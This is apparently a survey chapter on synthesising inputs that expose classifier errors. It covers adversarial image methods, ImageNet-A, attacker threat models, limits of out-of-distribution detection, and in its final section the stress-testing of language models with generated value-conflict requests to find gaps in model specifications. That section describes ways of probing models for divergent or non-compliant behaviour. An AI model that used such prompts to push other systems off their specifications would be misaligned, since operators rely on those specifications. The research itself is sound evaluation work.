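*SD-NAE*, a method from 2023, searches through the prompt of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The model converts a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" into a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. The search keeps the starting noise *z* fixed and adjusts only the vector *e* for "cat":

$$\min_e\; L\big(f(G(z;e))\big)+\lambda R(e,e_0)$$

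*L* is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and *R* penalises moving away from the original vector $e_0$. The allowed set is the set of images that vectors near $e_0$ produce. The search took only 20 small steps, so the vector couldn't move far and λ could be zero.

Against a ResNet-50, 43.5% of 200 searches produced an image that still showed the intended object but was misclassified. Adjusting the starting noise instead succeeded in 10% of searches, and adjusting the encoded prompt as a whole in 20%. The researchers judged the images themselves, some of which were absurd, and counted a search as a success if any of its steps produced a suitable image. They also hand-picked ten easily recognised classes, such as broccoli and lion, from those on which the classifier was at least 90% accurate. The result shows that errors often exist close to pictures the classifier gets right, but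 it doesn't measure how often the classifier would err on generated pictures in general.

Other methods add the classifier's gradient to each step of the diffusion process. Collins and colleagues found that this can produce almost the same picture as without the gradient, with a small pixel change that fools the classifier. The method is then effectively searching a norm ball around a generated image. NatADiff weakens the effect of such pixel changes by averaging the classifier's output over transformed copies of the image. It also steers the diffusion model towards a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one.

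The table shows how often three classifiers mislabelled images made to fool the first of them. In the last two rows, the wrong class was the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Classifier's gradient alone | 99.9% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 65.2% | 45.3% |

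The weaknesses PGD found were almost entirely specific to ResNet-50, while many NatADiff images also fooled the two transformers. But these rates use the class in the prompt as the true label. If the prompt is "banana and burger" and the picture mostly shows a banana, a classifier that predicts "banana" is right, and other good classifiers will predict it too. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from pictures that changed class.

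### Photographs that fool a classifier

The fourth set contains only unmodified photographs, so nobody has to argue that its members are realistic. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set called ImageNet-A by filtering a large collection:

1. Download photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
2. Discard a photograph if either of two ResNet-50s labels any of ten crops correctly or gives the correct class more than 15%.
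3. Limit each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, to 15 photographs.
4. Choose clear, correctly labelled examples by hand.

The automatic steps reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 1,452, of which 80 were chosen. The finished set has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, labelled about 2% of them correctly, though ordinary classifiers usually score over 90% on normal photographs of the same classes.

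Each failure is a real photograph that the classifier gets wrong, but the 2% doesn't measure how often this happens in general, because the filter removed the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The score also depends on how similar a classifier is to the filter. The two ResNet-50s used for filtering would score zero by construction. In 2019 the larger ResNeXt-101 reached 7.3%, and in 2022 Google's CoCa, a much larger model trained on billions of images, reached about 90%. ImageNet-A is therefore no longer hard for the strongest models, though filtering with one of them could produce a new hard test.

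Filtering can only find images that are already in the pool. Hendrycks and colleagues note that if they had used only ImageNet's own test images, some classes would have had none left after the first round. *SD-NAE* gives this limitation as its reason for synthesising images.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, although they show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether low confidence could distinguish these pictures from ordinary ones. ResNet-152 scored 18.0% on their measure, where chance is about 16.7%. They warn that the test becomes trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22K, the larger collection that supplied the pictures. Many current models have probably seen similar objects in training, so a high score on ImageNet-O would not show that they can recognise something new.

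Collins and colleagues used ImageNet-A to check whether their synthetic images resemble natural errors. They measured similarity by Fréchet inception distance, where lower means more similar. The NatADiff images in the table scored 95.9, slightly worse than ordinary photographs at 94.7. A version with randomly chosen wrong classes scored 77.3, but its images were of lower quality. An earlier method that edits real photographs scored 76.8. These scores are weak evidence that NatADiff reproduces the errors that occur in photographs.

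### Should the set match a real attacker?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on security should begin with what an attacker can actually do. They distinguish five cases:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | They found no convincing example |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must evade a copyright filter |
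| Anything that looks or sounds innocent | A voice command hidden in an advertisement |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | An image used to unlock a stolen phone |

Norm balls come closest to the first case, but some attackers can make larger changes. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also submit ordinary photographs until one fails, and a defence against small changes can make this attack easier. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 against PGD, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 89.2% to 81.9%, so an attacker would need about six photographs on average instead of nine. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 1.3% to 2.7%.

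Defences against small changes can also fail completely when other kinds of change are allowed. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits by altering only the background of each image, and the classifier got every image wrong. When they instead drew random lines across the digits, half of their attacks succeeded within six tries.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that norm balls don't match real threats well, but defend them as a precise test for comparing defences. They argue that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, had partly dissented in the first, arguing that the share of inputs that cause errors matters less than whether an attacker can find those errors easily and repeat them. How much ordinary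 accuracy to give up should then depend on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker.

Mangal and colleagues add that a proof needs an exact definition of the allowed inputs, and nobody has one for "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Some realistic changes do have exact definitions, such as rotating an image by no more than a set angle.

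Whether robustness within a norm ball is a minimum requirement depends on the attacker. If an attacker may submit any picture that preserves the content, the allowed pictures include the whole norm ball, so any failure in the ball counts. The argument is weaker when nobody controls individual pixels, as with a camera on a car. A model's robustness to one set of inputs also predicts little about its robustness to another. ViT-H resisted images made for other classifiers better than most models that Collins and colleagues tested, yet AutoAttack, a standard collection of small-change attacks, fooled it every time.

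*Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines allowed inputs by physical conditions, for systems that face an environment instead of an attacker. The method renders a 3D object and searches over settings such as lighting and camera position. The label comes from the object, so nobody has to check each image, provided the permitted settings keep the object recognisable. After 500 rounds of search, the average probability that a ResNet-34 assigned to the correct class had fallen from 69% to 13%.

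### Who decides the label

If an attacker may submit any picture, someone has to judge what it shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest built around this problem. Defenders submit a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It must label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, but it may abstain on anything an attacker sends. Attackers have full access to the program and win if they find a clear picture of one class that it labels as the other. The first defence to remain unbeaten for 90 days would win half the prize money.

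At least three people check each picture, and a single uncertain answer disqualifies it. The object must also be real, completely visible and at least half the size of the image. The contest is "unrestricted" only in how attackers make their pictures, because the judges' instructions define which pictures are allowed. Defenders can appeal to a review board, which collects more labels or decides for itself. Each team may submit only ten pictures a day because people have to look at every one.

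Better defences could make the judges' task harder. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a robust classifier trained on the contest's data. An attack on this classifier produced images with obvious features of the other class, such as traces of a bird in a picture of a bicycle. People are more likely to disagree about such pictures, and the contest would reject those they disagreed about.

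Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, include people's judgements in the definition itself. An edited photograph *x'* qualifies only if people would most often give it the same label as the original and the classifier gives it another. It must also look about as unmodified as the original:

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[R(x')]-\mathbb E[R(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta$$

*R* is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, and Δ is 0.2. Images are compared with the original collection rather than an ideal photograph, so poor lighting that is common in ImageNet doesn't count against them. In a study with 346 people, all six attacks tested failed this last condition. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, consistently flagged the images from four of the six, so it could help screen images but not replace the human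 raters. The failed images might still be useful to the pirate with the boxing match, whose viewers don't mind visible edits.

### Errors without doubt

A search for errors maximises the classifier's loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which requires knowing the true label *y*. A search for uncertainty needs only the classifier's output, and the two searches can lead to very different images. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels gives the true label a probability of 0.001. The loss is about 10 bits however the classifier divides the remaining probability. If the remainder all goes to one wrong label, predictive entropy is about 0.01 bits, but if it is spread evenly over the wrong labels, entropy is also about 10 bits.

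Classifiers made many of the errors above with high confidence. A ResNet-50 labelled one ImageNet-A photograph of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, so its prediction had less than 0.014 bits of entropy. A search for high entropy would miss that photograph, and it would rank ImageNet-O pictures near the bottom because Hendrycks and colleagues selected them for high confidence. An ensemble could reveal such errors if its members chose different labels, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that many classifiers fail on the same photographs, often because they rely on colour, texture or background.

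The contest rewards defenders for the same distinction. A program could win without classifying any attacker's picture correctly if it abstained whenever it would otherwise be wrong, so attackers have to find errors on which the program doesn't abstain. *SD-NAE* also outlines a search for the opposite kind of image, which would show a recognisable object but make the classifier's probabilities more equal, though it doesn't report testing this version.

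## Deciding which images are out-of-distribution

The methods described so far need a way to separate natural images from other images. An obvious approach is to train a generative model on natural images, use it to estimate the probability density *p(x)* of a new image, and treat the image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its density is low. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested checking a network's inputs this way, and the realism term λ log *p(x)* relies on the same idea.

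Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They used Glow, a generative model that calculates the exact density of any image. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table gives the average number of bits each model would need to encode one colour value of an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

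| Training images | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New photographs of the same kinds | 3.464 |
| Photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Photographs | A single uniform colour | 0.589 |
| Clothing | New clothing pictures | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Across an image's 3,072 colour values, a typical house number needed about 3,300 fewer bits than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. This made the house number about 2^3,300 times as likely under the model, although the model had not been trained on house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs. VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, had the same problem as Glow, and averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the result for photographs and house numbers.

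A search that used this model for its realism term would tend to produce blank images. An image of a single colour needs about 8,800 fewer bits than a typical photograph, while disagreement over two labels adds at most 1 bit to the score. A photograph on which the ensemble disagreed completely would score higher than a blank image only if λ were below about 0.0001.

Part of the explanation is that house numbers have less contrast. Their colour values have roughly the same averages as those of the photographs, but 11% to 21% less variance. Suppose a model has learned that every value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Images with the same average but half the standard deviation will then have a log density that is higher by 0.375 per value, or 1,152 per image. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of any set of images by making them greyer. *Why Normalizing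 Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) adds that models of Glow's type learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which has little to do with what the image shows.

### The first repairs

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that an image's likelihood can be misleading because the background can dominate it. It trains a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images and scores each new image by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) avoids training a second model by correcting for how simple an image is, so that plain images no longer score higher because of their simplicity. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the ratio does not fully solve the problem, because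 it still requires identifying the background statistics and training a model of them.

Another repair relies on the fact that random draws from a normal distribution with many dimensions almost never land near its centre, although the density is highest there. The same was true of BigGAN's latent vectors. With 3,072 values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the draws lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units from the centre, nearly always between 53 and 58. If the centre is a uniform grey image, that image has the highest density but practically never occurs.

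Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed rejecting images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. A distribution's typical set contains the inputs whose log density is close to its average value. For a batch of *M* images, the test accepts them if

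$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

where *H* is the average of −log *p* over the training images. To set ε, they repeatedly drew batches from images that they had kept out of training and looked at how far these strayed from *H*.

The test worked in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, but for the same pair of datasets the results varied drastically between types of generative model. It also reduces an image to a single number, so a picture that was partly blank and partly static might have an average likelihood, and a search could easily find one.

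### Changing the coordinates changes the outliers

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exactly correct density estimate does not determine which inputs are outliers. People often define outliers as whatever falls outside a region that holds, say, 95% of the probability, but infinitely many regions hold that much. For a standard normal distribution, one runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and another includes everything above −1.64. A third includes everything except the strip between −0.063 and 0.063, which makes outliers of the values in the very middle. Choosing between these regions requires a further rule, such as one based on density or typicality.

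Both candidates depend on how one measures the input. If *f* is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert\det J_f(x)\rvert}$$

*J* is the Jacobian, the table of slopes of *f* at *x*, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which *f* stretches a small volume there. Where *f* stretches the space, the same probability covers more volume, so the density falls. For example, if squares are equally likely to have any side length between 0 and 1, the density over side length is 1 for every square. But the density over area is 5 for a square with a side of 0.1 and 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9, so the larger square now looks more unusual.

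A suitable map can remove all differences in density. It replaces each value with the share of the distribution that lies below it. For a standard normal distribution, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987, and the new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With several coordinates, the map does this for each in turn, using its distribution conditional on the earlier ones. This works for any distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region. Afterwards the density is 1 everywhere, so ranking by density leaves every point tied. The log density is 0 everywhere, which is also its average, so the typicality test accepts every point. Yet these are the same inputs as before, since the map can be reversed without losing information.

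Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a map can put the points in almost any order of density. With two or more dimensions, a map can even swap the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution is therefore not enough to tell which images are unusual.

The earlier example of two networks that disagree most at *x* = 3 shows the effect. With λ = 0.3, the input 1 scores 0.25 and the input 3 scores 2.25 − 2.4 = −0.15, so the search should return 1. Replacing each *x* below 2 with 5*x* and each *x* above 2 with *x* + 8 stretches the axis fivefold below 2. The density at the old *x* = 1 then falls to a fifth, which lowers its score by 0.3 × ln 5, or 0.48, to about −0.23. The old *x* = 3 still scores −0.15, so it now scores higher. The stretch changes neither the networks' answers nor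 how often each input occurs. Any stretch by a factor of more than about 3.8 would have the same result.

Le Lan and Dinh also construct a case with coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most people looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels. But shades of black cover a thousand times as much of the colour space as white does, so black and white have about the same density. A test based on either density or typicality would pick out only the dark grey pixels.

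### Are some coordinates better than others?

The argument rests on Le Lan and Dinh's explicit principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input counts as an outlier should not change when it is described in different but equivalent coordinates. They compare this with classification, where a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after conversion to another file format. Whether the photograph is an outlier should likewise depend on what was photographed.

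In chemistry, there is a good case that some coordinates are better than others. The Boltzmann weight is a density over the positions of atoms in ordinary space, so someone who switches to bond angles has to correct for the stretching this change introduces. There is no comparable reason to prefer pixel values, which depend on how engineers designed camera sensors and image formats. Le Lan and Dinh also concede that people rarely choose a representation to mislead a detector, so their contrived maps do not show how often ordinary coordinates give bad answers.

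But preferring some coordinates means deciding which differences between images are large and which are small. The density doesn't contain that information, so it comes from the person choosing the coordinates. Someone who thinks a change of object matters more than a change of lighting can build this into the coordinates, and may well be right.

The problem partly applies to digital images too. Each stored image has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the images doesn't change these probabilities. But they still depend on how finely the format divides brightness. A camera that recorded five times as many brightness levels in dark areas would split each dark image into many slightly different ones, each with a smaller probability.

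Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing *p* by a second density *q*, which describes the background or the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates divides *p* and *q* by the same factor, so *p*/*q* stays the same, as do the likelihood ratios above. In the two-network example, a realism term of λ log(*p*/*q*) would give the same winner on either axis for a given *q*. But the winner is 1 if *q* is uniform along the original axis and 3 if it is uniform along the stretched one. The choice of *q* therefore replaces the choice of coordinates, but others can at least see and question it.

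The same difficulty affects *Ambiguity Detection*, a proposal for addressing the problem of inductive ambiguity that Taylor and colleagues described. An ordinary classifier divides the whole input space between its known classes. The proposal would penalise the classifier during training for the share of the space it assigns to those classes, so that most of the space stays "unknown". In an example borrowed from a talk on AI alignment, a learner given five burritos should find a rule that covers them and as little else as possible, while leaving room for new burritos.

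Measuring that share is hard because we learn little from random images about where a class ends. The proposal discusses using a VAE's latent space instead, but notes that this may rely on the assumption it was meant to avoid, that familiar data adequately represent the unfamiliar. The share also depends on the coordinates used to measure volume. In the two-network example, a model that treats inputs from 0 to 2 as in-distribution covers half of the range from 0 to 4. After the fivefold stretch it covers 83%, so the penalty for treating the same inputs as in-distribution rises by two thirds.

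### No detector works against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a limit that doesn't involve coordinates. If a detector reduces a single input to a score that doesn't completely identify that input, it does no better than chance against some other distributions, even if it has perfect knowledge of the reference distribution.

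Suppose, for example, that the reference is a fair die and the alternative is a loaded one that always lands on six. Every throw of either die has a probability of 1/6 under the reference, so the likelihood of a single throw can't distinguish them. A detector that flags every six would catch this loaded die, but it would also flag one fair throw in six and would never catch a die that always lands on five. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a two-dimensional normal distribution, moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The points then look different as a group, but their densities under the original distribution are distributed as before. Anyone who compares detectors therefore has to say which alternatives matter.

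Zhang and colleagues also reject typicality as the explanation for the house numbers. If the house numbers lay in a high-density part of the distribution behind CIFAR-10, that distribution would occasionally produce one, which they find implausible, and no detector could separate the two sets perfectly.

The typical set also seems arbitrary to them. Consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the sequence of 100 heads, although that sequence is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. By the reasoning behind the test, the removed sequence would now be the outlier.

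Their own explanation is that the models make errors that hardly affect the images they generate. Suppose there are a million possible photographs, all equally likely, and 100 house numbers that should have a probability of zero. If a model moves just over 0.01% of its probability to the house numbers, spread evenly, each becomes more likely than any photograph. Only about one generated image in 10,000 would be a house number, and the model's average log-likelihood on real photographs would barely change, from −13.8155 to −13.8156. On this view, the typicality test works because it corrects for a known error, the abnormally high likelihoods of house numbers. This error is more serious for a search than for a generator, because maximising likelihood will lead the search to the images whose likelihoods are wrongly high.

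If Zhang and colleagues are right that the two sets don't overlap, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and no change of coordinates could raise that above the density of an in-distribution image. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to either set would make them overlap, and that nobody knows whether real anomalies are impossible or only rare. Zhang and colleagues call their own assumption untestable. For input synthesis, though, the inputs that matter are rare but possible, such as a tank under cloud. The search therefore has to rank inputs inside the distribution, and the choice of coordinates affects that ranking.

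### What a detector can learn from ordinary inputs alone

The impossibility result leaves open which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study a learner that sees only ordinary inputs in training and must later distinguish them from others. They ask whether it can reach any chosen accuracy, and whether the number of examples it needs can be known in advance.

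| Assumption | Can it learn? | Is the number of examples known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of input never overlap | No | – |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Only with a known limit on how far the ordinary inputs extend |
| No overlap, and one kind has a density that changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | Only with the same limit |
| No overlap, and the ordinary inputs fill a convex region | No, with two or more dimensions | – |
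| As in the previous row, and the ordinary inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

A lack of overlap between ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs is not enough to learn the boundary, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries. Without further assumptions, if half of the later inputs are out-of-distribution, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error rate below 25%. This result disproved an earlier conjecture about when such learning is possible. If the gap between the two kinds of input is known, the learner can accept everything within that distance of a training example. If the ordinary inputs come from a convex region, it can accept everything between its examples. This fails if nearly all the ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a disc, because the area between any finite number of them leaves out almost the whole edge. Requiring the ordinary inputs to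 have a density rules this case out.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties of this kind, but they do not prove that images have them. Gaps, limits on how fast a density changes, and convexity all depend on distances or straight lines, so assuming any of them again means assuming something about the coordinates.

### An uncertain input may be perfectly ordinary

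Many detectors use an existing classifier instead of estimating a density. They flag inputs for which the classifier is uncertain, or whose features are far from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that uncertainty about an image's label is different from uncertainty about where the image came from.

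They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). Then they tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far each picture's features lay from the average of the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the features. This gave an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.537. AUROC, also used in the earlier table of misprediction detectors, is here the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', because the network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

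A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD). Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, and classifiers are unsure which one to name. Measures of uncertainty separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers are also confident about many OOD images. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of OOD images.

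Epistemic uncertainty doesn't fix this, and it can become less useful as the training data grow. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a classifier on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated how uncertain its weights were. More training images reduced that uncertainty, and OOD detection got worse. With unlimited data the uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. Wimmer and colleagues' uncoloured zeros also suggest that epistemic uncertainty is a poor measure of unfamiliarity, since the zeros were equally unfamiliar to all the ensembles, yet some ensembles disagreed about them much more than others.

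This criticism is less of a problem for the searches in the earlier sections, which look for inputs whose labels the data don't determine. A sufficiently varied ensemble can still disagree about a tank under cloud, however many photographs of tanks in sunshine the army adds. But a search for disagreement can't map everything that is out-of-distribution, because it would never find the dogs that the models confidently classify as cats.

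Better generative models don't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by their true density under the ordinary distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ordinary inputs far to the left reaches about 0.92, because its density falls as inputs move right, towards the OOD ones. The goal is to estimate the probability that *x* is OOD, which depends on *p*(*x* | OOD)/*p*(*x*). This is the inverse of Le Lan and Dinh's ratio, and it also requires a description of the OOD inputs.

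### Naming the shift that matters

"Out-of-distribution" covers at least two situations that call for different responses. In a semantic shift, the image shows a class that the classifier doesn't have, so every available label is wrong. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, for example through noise, a new camera or an unusual viewpoint. The old labels still apply, so the classifier should usually label the image correctly despite the change instead of abstaining.

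Consider a colour photograph of the number 3 on a front door:

| Reference distribution | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Photographs of house numbers | In-distribution |
| Handwritten digits | OOD because of its appearance, although "3" is still the right label |
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | OOD because of its class, and no available label fits |

The image is identical in all three rows. Similarly, ImageNet-O, the collection of pictures outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, is in-distribution relative to the larger collection it came from. In active learning, asking a person to label the photograph of the 3 would be useful for a program that reads handwriting, because the person can supply a label the program needs, but for the animal and vehicle classifier the person could only answer "none of these".

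Treating the two shifts alike can do harm. Outlier exposure, a common remedy, trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. When Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

Another option is to add a class for "anything else", but someone has to choose its examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) ask whether such a class should include every possible array of pixels or only natural images. Anyone synthesising inputs faces the same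 question when deciding which images to allow.

Detectors can still be useful to someone who knows what shift to expect. A hospital that worries about scans from a new machine can collect some, test several detectors on them and keep the best. Weiss and colleagues' comparison supports testing several, because the best detector depended on the kind of problem image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on many more classes also generally improves detection, because the network then tends to learn more features. But the features of the largest model they tested did not fully separate ImageNet's classes from similar new ones. A simple classifier trained on those features, with labelled examples of both, still had an error of more than 5%.

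A detector's good result on the named shift is only weak evidence that it will do well on others. Shafaei and colleagues adjusted each detector using one set of outliers and then tested it on a different set, across 308 combinations of three datasets. They found that the usual method, which uses the same kind of outliers for both steps, made the detectors look better than they were. On larger and more realistic images, the detectors' accuracy fell towards chance.

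## Language models: prompts that divide models and prompts that look real

A search through images can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the score rises. Text has no such small steps, because nothing lies between "dog" and "cat" in a sentence, so the search has to swap whole words or ask a language model to write new candidates. A vocabulary of 29,157 words allows about 5×10^35 eight-word sequences, but only 233,248 of them differ from a given one in exactly one word. A program can score all of those, make the best swap and repeat until no swap raises the score, though it may end at a local maximum.

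Natural text is also hard to define. Reddit comments, chatbot conversations and programming sessions are all natural, but a typical input from one can be out-of-distribution for another.

### Swapping words

*Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) introduced the first synthesised text queries for active learning. Many text classifiers of the time represented a sentence by the words it contained, ignoring their order. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" therefore have the same word list, and most word lists don't correspond to any sentence, so a search over them could not produce a question for a person to answer.

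Zarecki and Markovitch therefore altered the sentences themselves. Their search started from ten labelled sentences and looked for altered versions that made the classifier uncertain. Each step replaced a noun, verb or adjective with one of the ten words closest to it in meaning and use, and kept the grammatical structure. On five tasks, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones, the resulting sentences improved the classifier more than randomly altered ones did. But a program trained on the full dataset supplied the labels, so the test doesn't show that people could have labelled these sentences.

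Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the idea of controversial images to sentences. They asked 100 people which sentence in each pair of eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models gave the sentences. The models ranged from tables of how often two or three words occur together to GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019.

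For random pairs of Reddit sentences, the models mostly preferred the same sentence. Golan and colleagues therefore searched for pairs that two models ranked in opposite order. They found some among existing sentences and made others by replacing words in a natural sentence *n*:

$$\min_s\; \log p_R(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_A(s)\ge\log p_A(n)$$

The search lowers the new sentence's probability under model *R* as far as it can, while keeping its probability under model *A* at least as high as the original sentence's. Swapping the models' roles gives the second sentence of the pair. One search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", and the other turned it into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

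| Pairs of sentences | Pairs on which at least nine of ten people agreed | Which models predicted people best |
|---|---|---|
| Random natural | 52.2% | No significant differences |
| Natural, ranked in opposite order | 36.6% | GPT-2, ahead of all but RoBERTa |
| Synthetic, ranked in opposite order | 60.0% | GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, ahead of the other six |

The synthetic pairs separated the models better, and the three weakest models scored far below 50% on them. People also agreed more about synthetic pairs than about controversial natural ones, probably because two natural sentences can both be plausible, while word swaps often leave one sentence less plausible than the other.

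But the constraint did not keep the sentences natural. When people chose between an original sentence and its altered version, they tended to prefer the original, even though model *A* rated the altered one at least as probable. This happened whichever of the nine models served as *A*. The search could exploit errors in the model that was supposed to keep the sentences realistic, as it can when chemists compute Boltzmann weights from the potentials under test.

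Golan and colleagues also found that less probable starting sentences usually led to stronger disagreement, so they ran 100 searches for each pair of models and kept ten, chosen to cover the full range of starting probabilities.

### Prompts written by other models

Newer language models write fluent text, so researchers can ask them for candidates instead of swapping words. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Their method works as follows:

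1. Draw random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Have one of three language models write a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values.
3. Add two versions of the request, each biased towards one of the values.
4. Collect answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
5. Have a language model describe a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and place each real answer on this scale.

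In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The disagreement score for a request is the standard deviation of the models' positions, taken for whichever of the two values divides them more:

$$D=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\operatorname{std}(r_1^v,\dots,r_{12}^v)$$

Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Twelve models split evenly between 3 and 6 produce a score of exactly 1.5, but one model at 6 and eleven at 0 produce 1.66. A high score can therefore mean either a general split or a single outlier.

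Of 300,000 varied requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced significant disagreement among most of the models. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because every request was designed to create a conflict between a random pair of values. Serious biological and chemical risks were underrepresented because the models used to generate the requests refused to write many sensitive ones.

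To connect disagreement with gaps in a specification, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
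| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

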